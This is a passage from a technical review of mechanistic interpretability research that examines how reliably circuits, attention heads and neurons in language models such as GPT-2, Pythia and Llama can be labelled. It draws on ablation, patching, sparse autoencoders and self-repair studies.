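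Connections that ACDC selected in only one condition are the obvious candidates for a label like "rare-word connection". Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three repeats. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the strict core of Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. So these connections contribute to accuracy, but they help nearly as much with other kinds of words.

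Many of the connections selected in one condition also seem to have been borderline choices. The researchers used a gradient method to rank all the connections by importance, then took a top group as large as ACDC's circuit. Between 59% and 84% of the connections selected in one condition fell outside this group, compared with 20% to 32% of the strict core.

In another test, which didn't use circuits, the researchers inserted the residual stream from the last position of one prompt into a run on another prompt. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band changed this by at most 0.4 points. Frequency did affect how early the prediction settled. In Pythia-1.4B, this happened about 61% of the way through the layers for the most common words and 90% for the rarest.

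### Could the tests have missed a difference?

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. Part of this gap arises because rare words are harder. Even the circuits found with rare words averaged only about 83% on them. Circuit size explains the remaining 11 points better than specialization into separate mechanisms would, because the rare-word circuits are larger, with about 2,500 connections against 2,100, and did at least as well on common words as the common-word circuits did.

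Connections selected in a single condition also helped that condition slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to their ablation method, because the advantage was no longer significant when they used zeros or averages as replacement values. A small advantage is still possible, however. In the three largest models, the circuits got almost everything wrong with zeros, which left no performance to compare. With averages, the estimated advantage in those models was larger than before, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant.

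The comparison also has limited statistical power. It had an 80% chance of detecting a home advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Even this estimate treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they come from only three sets of prompts. The power to detect the difference in overlap was 69% in Pythia-1B, and reaching 80% would take five repeats instead of three. The searches had already used about 736 hours of GPU time.

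Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers as a positive control, to check that their method can detect a large difference. Each prompt begins with one of two cues. The model has to copy a word from the prompt after the first cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table after the second. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recalling the table depended on MLPs.

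The same search then found different circuits for the two rules in all six models. Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits from different rules. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 58% when a circuit for one rule was used for the other, and the extra connections for one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them, but it may miss subtler differences in ordinary language models.

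A second set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, gave a similar result. The looser core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, and only Pythia-410M showed a significant home advantage, of 1.9 points. Neither experiment could detect different features inside the same component, or specialization at particular token positions, because ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all positions at once.

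### Whole components or single connections

Many circuit studies keep whole components when they test a circuit, so a head in the circuit can still send its output through connections outside it. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this method with keeping only the selected connections. For the strict core of Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 97% with whole components and 12% with only the selected connections, a difference of 85 points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points.

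They call this inflation, which is fair if the claim is about connections. But a label like "name mover" describes a head, and for such labels the result is more encouraging. The strict core of Pythia-1.4B already contained enough components to do the task but was missing connections between them. As with reworded prompts, the important heads can therefore be more stable than their connections. Keeping whole components is still the easier test, since it leaves many more connections working.

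Bayat Makou and colleagues also labeled the heads themselves, using the attention each head pays from the last position. The main thresholds were:

- "Previous token": more than 20% of attention on the token just before.
- "Sink": more than 30% on the first token of the text.
- "Induction": more than 15% on the earlier occurrence of the current word.

They labeled most of the remaining heads "diffuse". The labels agreed across the three sets of prompts for 77% to 87% of heads, which is well above chance. Random labels in the same proportions would agree between two sets for about 31% to 52% of heads, depending on the model. But sink and diffuse heads make up most of the total and induction heads only 2% to 6%, so the overall agreement could be high even if the induction label often moved from one head to another.

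Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels. The usual definition of an induction head requires attention to the word *after* the earlier occurrence, since that is the word to copy. Switching to this definition changed the labels of 13% of heads. It picked out 100 of the 1,088 heads in the five models, including 25 in Pythia-1.4B, all of which belonged to the strict core. So the heads one would expect to do the copying were present in every condition, but the number of heads labelled as induction heads depends on the thresholds and definition the researcher chooses.

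### When two kinds of ablation disagree

Changing the replacement value in an ablation can change whether a component seems necessary. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a model whose mechanism was known because researchers had compiled it from a program. At each position in a string, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". Its one active attention head uses its direct connection from the input only to get the positions of the characters.

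Setting this connection to zero removes the information about position, and the model fails. Replacing its value with the one from another string changes nothing, because the third character is in third position in every string. An average taken separately at each position would also preserve this information. A researcher using zero ablation would therefore conclude that the head needs its direct input, while one using this kind of mean ablation would conclude that it doesn't. Both would be right about what they measured, because the head needs the position information but doesn't need anything from this connection that differs between strings.

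Such choices also affect the score of the IOI circuit, which was 87% in the original study. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit, varying whether they ablated heads or connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they ablated every token position. The score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A score below 0% means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

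Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with three formal tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random.

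Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and the circuit for later years failed all three. Equivalence is a very strict test. A circuit that recovered 99% of the model's margin on every prompt would fail it, because the full model would always do slightly better. Shi and colleagues also found that the discovered circuits were far from random selections of connections. The failures show that these circuits describe the models imperfectly, but they don't show that the labels of the circuits' main heads are wrong.

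### No mechanism, or many descriptions of one

Unstable circuits could mean that the search never found a mechanism, or that many descriptions fit the same one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how many descriptions can fit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations per circuit.

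One component can have more than one valid label. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts activations above 0.3 as "on", but AND if the cutoff is 0.7. Either label can be part of a correct explanation of how a network computes XOR, as long as the later neurons are explained in a way that is consistent with it.

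The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. Language models also have to do many things with the same components, so they may be less ambiguous than their size suggests, but nobody can count the interpretations in a model that large.

For the copying task, the evidence suggests that the different circuits describe one mechanism. ACDC's circuits work on new prompts and with other kinds of words, which they wouldn't if ACDC had found only noise. The evidence is weaker for the resampled circuits in the study of variance, whose outputs differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts on average. Some of those searches may not have found a mechanism. Méloux and colleagues note in that study that the instability could come from several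 equally valid circuits, too little data or inaccurate estimates.

Even for copying, the evidence doesn't fully show that the circuits are one mechanism. Two circuits can give the same answers by different steps, as in the XOR network. The model may also contain several routes to the answer, which Bayat Makou and colleagues do not rule out. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, which is evidence against completely separate routes, but the routes could share some essential connections and differ elsewhere. Testing for such routes would require removing several circuits together, and later components can make up for some of the loss.

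How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is meant to predict or control a model's behavior. But a connection that turns up in only one of three repeats is a poor candidate for a label, whether or not the explanation has to be unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, keeping what most of them select, and testing each circuit on the other conditions before calling any part of it specialized.

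## What a named component does on other text

IOI sentences and lists of random words make up a tiny part of the text a language model processes. A component's label can hold up every time researchers reword the prompts or repeat the search, and the component can still do something unrelated in a news article or a list of links. Researchers have to study the component on large samples of ordinary text to find out whether it does.

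Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons. BERT is an early Google model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. For a sample of neurons in the last layer, the researchers read the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences depended on the dataset:

- In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of a song.
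- In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event.
- In novels, someone took an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

Any of these patterns would have made a reasonable label, and a researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

In the same study, two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of lists of random sentences, so the sentences in a neuron's list do tend to have something in common. However, the annotators found patterns about as often (82%) when the sentences were sorted along a random direction. A readable list of top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a neuron for the concept the list suggests.

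Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction within a region therefore tend to be neighbors, and so resemble each other, whatever the direction means. They also examined whether particular words became steadily more common or rarer as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the word–neuron pairs they examined showed such a trend. The trend went the same way in both novels and Wikipedia passages for 5.9% of pairs, about twice what chance would give.

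Mixing datasets may reduce the illusion, but it is safer to read a separate list of top examples for each dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its neuron labels are less exposed to the illusion because each set of top prompts comes from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. But when Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, the activations of the two top-ten lists didn't overlap in 62% of cases. In those cases, a combined top ten would contain sentences from only one dataset and could hide what the neuron responds to in the other.

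### Superposition

We can't tell from that study whether the neurons had several functions, because even a random direction produced different patterns in different datasets. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model benefits from representing more features, such as topics or grammatical properties, than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving them directions that aren't all at right angles, so that each neuron helps represent several features.

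Suppose a model has two neurons and needs to represent three topics. It can place them 120 degrees apart in the plane:

| Topic of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Sport | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Law | 0 | −1 |

A later layer reads off a topic by multiplying the two activations by that topic's row and adding the results. For a text about music, this gives about 1 for music and −0.5 for each of the other two topics. If the layer treats negative values as zero, only music remains. A text about both music and sport gives 0.5 for each, which is weaker but still correct. With all three topics at once, the activations cancel and the information is lost. So superposition works well as long as few features are present at the same time.

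Neuron 2 responds equally to music and sport. A researcher who looked only at concert reviews and court rulings would call it a music neuron, and one who looked at match reports instead of concert reviews would call it a sport neuron. Both labels would describe real responses. It would be better to label the direction for music, which combines the two neurons, so researchers train sparse autoencoders to find such directions.

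Attention heads can have several functions even without superposition. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per position, so it can output quite different information for different kinds of text.

### Heads with more than one job

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how many attention heads do more than one thing. They trained an autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. For each of the model's 144 heads, they used the autoencoder's weights to pick the ten features the head contributes to most, then read the text that activates those features. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads. The researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

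This estimate is rough because it depends on human judgment about which features are related, and because the autoencoder may split one function into several features or miss a function altogether. Kissane and colleagues note that they may have overlooked some heads with a single role. They call the 14 heads only candidates because ten related features don't prove that a head has no other role.

Kissane and colleagues confirmed the result for head 10.2 without using the autoencoder. The head's top features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" is followed by "Image 5/8", and that it predicts the random-looking characters (base64 text) at the end of a web link, for example after "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote a set of prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 did the most damage on both sets. They didn't compare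 it with heads in other layers, so it may not be the most important head for either task in the whole model.

Head 10.2 is also one of the eight backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Its behavior on sentences about John and Mary gives no reason to expect that it helps complete web links.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for behavior that a head's label left out. A successor head turns an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They gave a head this label if its weights did this for more than half of a list of numbers, days, months and letters, and they found such heads in several model families. They studied the highest-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, on 128 random passages from the Pile. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and recorded how much worse the model predicted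 the next token.

Succession accounted for 38% of head 12.0's total benefit on ordinary text. The head also helps complete acronyms, for example by continuing "Microsoft Test Manager (" with "MT". It promotes numbers that are larger than an earlier one but not the next in order, and it sometimes copies. About 29% of the benefit fit none of these descriptions. "Successor head" is thus the best short name for the head, but it describes less than half of the benefit.

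Gould and colleagues found the combination surprising because superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, and succession and acronyms can both be relevant in the same text. For example, either "Second" or "FLC" could follow "the First Limited Corporation".

However, a head that meets the criteria for two labels doesn't always have two functions. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) tested every head in BERT for several roles separately, using 1,000 inputs for each of four tasks. They assigned a role to a head if its average attention to the tokens the role calls for was reliably more than three times its average attention to all tokens. On average, 71% of the heads that attend to grammatically related words also qualified as heads that attend to nearby words.

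Pande and colleagues point out that grammatically related words are often close together. Many of these heads may therefore have one behavior that satisfies two definitions. To tell which definition is right, a researcher would need sentences where the related words are far apart. One function can also look like several because researchers have observed it on different prompts.

### Three names for head 10.7

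Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is the best-studied example. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover, and Ortu and colleagues found that it favors a known fact over a false statement in the prompt. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed a more general function that would explain both:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
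2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. It lowers the token's score, which leaves more probability for alternatives such as "war".

The weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change tokens' scores if it attended to each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores would fall most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were about to predict a given token. For 96% of tokens, it would attend to that same token more than to any other.

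They then examined the head on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. In a sample from the 5% of positions where the head was most useful, 80% were cases of copy suppression. The most suppressed word was sometimes closely related to the word in the text, rather than identical to it, such as "prison" after "prisons". Words like "of" and "the" were the main exceptions.

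To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its output except copy suppression. They kept only what the head takes from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and of this, only the part that lowers the score of the token it came from. They scored the result as

share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole effect removed)

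where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values. A score of 100% would mean that copy suppression alone reproduces the original output. A score of 0% would mean that keeping it is no better than removing the head's contribution entirely.

The share was 76.9%. This covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which is most of its effect, and excludes what it does through later components. When McDougall and colleagues used the average change in prediction error instead of D, the share was 82%, but in that average, improvements on some tokens cancel deterioration on others. When they counted changes in both directions as deviations, the share fell to 45%. They attribute the lower figure to the many positions where the head makes little difference.

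In a control, the same procedure also gave more than 50% for many other heads in the last three layers, most of which nobody would call copy suppression heads. Head 10.7's 76.9% was the highest score, so the label does distinguish it from the others, but only the part of its score above what ordinary heads reach is good evidence of copy suppression.

Copy suppression also predicts how head 10.7 behaves on tasks unrelated to its discovery. Researchers had earlier described "anti-induction heads", which make a model less likely to continue a repeated sequence. McDougall and colleagues measured how strongly heads in several models do this and how strongly they suppress the correct name in IOI. Among heads that did both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 scored high on both.

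The labels "copy suppression head" and "head that favors facts" lead to different predictions when the statement in the prompt is true. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by replacing the false answers in the prompts of Ortu and colleagues with correct ones, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". They then multiplied the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the stated answer. If these heads suppress only falsehoods, this change should do little harm to the model's accuracy, but if they suppress copying in general, the model should give the right answer less often.

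GPT-2 small's share of correct answers fell below 90% when Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. The same change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B also brought the share below 70%, mostly because the model continued with "the" or "also" instead. The test is limited because it strengthens the heads far beyond their normal range and changes two or three together. But the drop in correct answers is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that checks whether a statement is true.

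Another test explains why the heads had seemed to promote facts. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contains the right answer, as "Honda Aviator" contains "Honda". When Campregher and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by ten, GPT-2 small gave the right answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the right one nor the false one. Once the heads have suppressed the copied word, the model seems to need another source for the right answer.

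| Name for head 10.7 | Text it came from | Problem on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Negative name mover | IOI sentences | The head also suppresses words that aren't names |
| Head that favors facts | False statements about companies, places and so on | Strengthening it also suppresses true statements |
| Copy suppression head | Web pages | Leaves 18% to 55% of the direct effect unexplained, depending on the measure |

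"Copy suppression head" fits best. "Negative name mover" is accurate for IOI but too narrow, and the name about facts describes a common result of the head's function rather than the function itself. Even the best name isn't enough to fully predict when the head will act, and McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain precisely when or how strongly it suppresses a word.

The topic can also change what a head appears to do. In GPT-2 small, each of the heads that most affect whether the model prefers the fact or the false answer favored the same one for every category of answer that Campregher and colleagues tested. But in Pythia 6.9B, head 24.5 favored the false answer when the answer was a place and the fact when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have ignored the head despite its large effect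 on many individual prompts.

### Labels that were too narrow or too broad

The label "name mover" has the same problem as "negative name mover". Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a color task that involves no names. The model reads, for example, that a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and has to give the color of the pencil. In GPT-2 medium, heads 15.14 and 16.15 copied the answer in both tasks, so Merullo and colleagues call them simply mover heads. The original observation was correct, but "name" described the prompts more than the head.

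In IOI, the inhibition heads steer the mover heads' attention away from the wrong name. In the color task, they were active but spread their attention over several color words, including the right one, so they didn't help the model choose. Other heads, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, passed the mover heads information about which object the question was about. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colors at random.

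Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads to make this part of the model work as it does in IOI, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads responded to the adjusted signal as the IOI circuit predicts. So "inhibition head" correctly describes an effect these heads can have on the mover heads, but the model may not use this effect well, or at all, on another task. The two tasks are also quite similar, since both require choosing one item from a short list. They mention that a published circuit for comparing numbers has almost no overlap with the one for IOI.

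A label can also be too broad. GPT-2 small has two heads in layer 5 that looked redundant. The label "induction head" is correct for both, but it hides a difference in which text they respond to. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5 continues a sequence after a single repeated token, while head 5.1 mostly needs at least two. When the researchers changed real text with longer repetitions so that only one token still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

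### A label that failed a control

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) withdrew a label after a better experiment. The study looked for heads that detect whether a token has appeared before and compared them to Bloom filters, a compact way for a program to record which items it has seen. A Bloom filter never misses an item it has recorded, but it sometimes reports a new item as already seen, more often as it fills up.

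Heads 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0 in GPT-2 small seemed to fit. Each attended from a repeated word to its first occurrence at least 50 times as much as from a new word to a random earlier position. Head 3.0 looked like the best match. As the number of different tokens in the prompt grew, the head responded more often to words that hadn't appeared before, and the increase closely matched the formula for a Bloom filter (R² = 0.99).

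However, prompts with more different tokens were also longer. Balogh repeated the experiment with all prompts at 200 tokens, varying only how many of the tokens were different:

| Different tokens | Head 0.1 | Head 0.5 | Head 1.11 | Head 3.0 | Control heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

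The percentages show how often a head responded to a new word. Head 3.0 responded to every new word, as did heads that nobody suspected of detecting repetition. Balogh therefore reclassified head 3.0 as a prefix-attention head, which attends to earlier text in general. Only head 1.11 behaved like a Bloom filter, and it was full after about 20 different tokens. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 made too few mistakes to fit the Bloom filter formula, so "membership tester" describes them better.

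The new label for head 3.0 isn't fully convincing either. On Wikipedia articles, the head gave repeated words about 15 times as much attention as other words, while control heads gave them slightly less than other words. A head that attended to all earlier text alike wouldn't favor repeated words. Balogh suggests that head 3.0 may combine broad attention with some sensitivity to which token it sees. The 100% response rate may also be partly due to the measure, which counts a response whenever the head gives more than a tenth of its attention to the earlier text. The control is strong evidence against calling head 3.0 a Bloom filter, but weaker evidence that it doesn't detect repetition at all. Wang and colleagues had listed it as a duplicate token head in the IOI circuit, although it ranked only 50th of 144 heads when Balogh scored them for that role.

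Balogh also ablated all four heads together to see whether they matter only when words repeat. The result depended on what replaced the heads' outputs. Setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 14.3% on sentences with a repeated word and had no clear effect on other sentences. Replacing them with their averages raised perplexity by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. Balogh considers using averages more reliable and concludes that the heads also help process text without repeated words.

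## Removing, restoring and moving a component

A "math head" might do math on its own, as the name suggests, or it might share the work with many other components or supply something they need to do the math. Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by removing a component's output, putting it back, or moving it into another prompt.

### Removing a few heads

Some abilities depend heavily on very few heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched six Llama and Qwen models for the heads that matter most for math, code, swearing and rhyming. They set the outputs of an ability's top five heads to zero, then tested the model on that ability and on four general benchmarks. The table shows the change in percentage points for two of the models.

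| Ability | Llama 3.1 8B, this ability | Llama 3.1 8B, general | Qwen 2.5 7B, this ability | Qwen 2.5 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | −40.6 | −1.0 | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Code | −11.7 | −0.7 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Swearing | −80.0 | −0.5 | −61.2 | −0.3 |
| Rhyming | −18.3 | −2.7 | −27.7 | −3.6 |

Testing each head separately would take 1,024 evaluations in Llama 3.1 8B. For math, Bair and colleagues needed only 100. In each one, they ablated a random 2% of the heads and measured accuracy on 100 problems. They then fitted the equation

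accuracy in run i = baseline + sum of the effects of all heads ablated in run i

with a regression method that sets most of the effects to zero. This assumes that only a few heads matter much and that their effects roughly add up.

Several checks support the label "math head" in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the heads found with word problems lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points, and removing the heads found with arithmetic lowered accuracy on word problems by 37. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages lowered accuracy nearly as much as replacing them with zeros, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. Two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, together accounted for a drop of 35 points, which was most of the effect. An earlier study of arithmetic had also singled out these two heads and found that 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and 15.13 to the second.

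The other three heads' places on the list are less certain. Bair and colleagues compared their search with a ranking from ablating every head separately. With 100 runs, the search found on average a third of that ranking's top five heads, and with 300 runs it found about half. The researchers attribute the misses to the small effects of the heads below the top two. Some of the heads they found also belong to the same group. In these models, heads in a group share the weights that determine what they read and pass on, and differ only in the weights that determine where they attend, so the label may fit the group better than any single head in it.

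These results don't show that the five heads can do math on their own. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads for a task and ablated most of the others, the model did quite poorly. They conclude that the heads are necessary but not sufficient, and that critical processing happens elsewhere in the network.

A head can also be necessary for math because it is necessary for almost everything. Removing head 1.31 in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on word problems by 77 points, more than removing all five math heads, but it also lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, by 48 points. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and left them out of their lists. After they removed another universal head, 1.29, the model often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning or gave the same piece of code regardless of the question. Someone using only math tests would have labeled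 both heads as math heads.

The choice of control tests can change a label in less obvious ways. Bair and colleagues also looked for heads behind a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head brought accuracy close to chance, so it could easily have been labeled a "hazardous knowledge head". But the same ablation hurt performance just as much on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and had little effect on the other general benchmarks. Both affected tests ask knowledge questions in multiple-choice form, so Bair and colleagues called it a knowledge-based multiple-choice head. Researchers who remove heads to find those responsible for refusal face the same problem.

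The swearing result is ambiguous for another reason. The score is the number of swear words in the answers to twelve prompts, such as a request for words to filter out of a blog. A model could score low because it has lost the ability to produce swear words or because it refuses more often.

### When the rest of the model compensates

A small drop after an ablation is harder to interpret than a large one, because other components may compensate, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole attention layers. They studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they measured two things:

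- **Direct effect:** how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer, according to the logit lens.
- **Total effect:** how much that score falls when the layer's output is swapped for its output on another prompt.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call the increase in another attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, though the replacement was only partial.

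Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but it didn't follow any simple rule. For the same head, the repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another, where the model did better without the head.

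Part of the repair doesn't come from any head or MLP. Before a model computes its output, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head in the last layer

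change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. A change of about 2% in the divisor makes up for more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. They also looked at the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. This is another reason why the choice of replacement value affects the result.

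In many newer models, one layer counteracts another even without an ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of neighboring layers' contributions to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. Unrelated random vectors with this many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within 0.02 of zero.

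Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's contribution to see how the next layer responded. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it completely, the next layer added something that pointed the same way as the missing contribution, especially early in the model. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that this compensation may be unrelated to the ordinary corrections.

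These corrections suggest another reason for small ablation effects. If one layer adds 0.5 to a score and the next layer normally takes 0.2 of it away, removing the first layer may lower the score by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. No other layer has taken over the missing layer's function in such a case. This fits McGrath and colleagues' observation that later MLPs lower the score less after an ablation.

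If backup heads do the same job as the ablated head, the function is in several places. If the repair comes from LayerNorm or a missing correction, the function may still be in one head, and the ablation understates how much that head contributes. Researchers can't tell which of these has happened from a small drop in performance.

Because of the corrections, part of what a head writes in a Llama model may be gone one layer later, so a label that accurately describes the head's output could poorly describe its influence on the answer. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the corrections in GPT-2, where researchers coined many of the best-known names for heads.

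### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers can also locate a behavior by restoring activations. In causal tracing, they disrupt the subject of a factual prompt, then use activation patching to restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the right answer, that layer is a natural candidate for where the model stores the fact.

In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether the layers identified by tracing are also the best ones to edit to change a model's answer. The tracing results didn't predict where editing worked best. Bair and colleagues describe the finding more cautiously, saying that editing the located weights isn't always the most effective way to change a model's behavior.

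The two results can both be true, because an edit can succeed without changing the stored fact, for example by adding the new answer to the residual stream at some other point before the output. So successful editing at a layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there, and tracing is a poor guide for someone who wants to remove the fact.

### Four tests for the same head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often combine when they give a head a role:

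| Test | Procedure | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero and compare the damage on several tasks | This task depends on the head more than the others do |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier on the head's output | The output contains information about the task |
| Same-prompt repair | Ablate the head, then restore its original output at some positions | The head's contribution at those positions is what was missing |
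| Transfer | Put the head's output from one prompt into a prompt that asks for a different operation | The output can make the model carry out the first operation |

Transfer is the most demanding of the four tests because it is the only one that takes a head's output out of its original context. If the output stands for "add", inserting it into a prompt that asks for subtraction should push the model toward addition.

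Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five task families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. Factual recall served as a control. The ablations covered 18 combinations of model and task family, counting factual recall. In 13 of them, Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal did clearly more damage to the target task than to any other. Quirke ran the transfer test with its full set of controls on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations without factual recall, including every model and all five task families.

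A classifier could identify the task family from the outputs of the five selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy. But random heads from the same layers separated the families as well or better. Information about the task family is evidently so common in these layers that we learn little about a particular head by decoding it from that head's output.

### Adding and subtracting hours

Clock arithmetic in Qwen looked like a good candidate for transfer. Its prompts ask what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486, a factor of 1.6.

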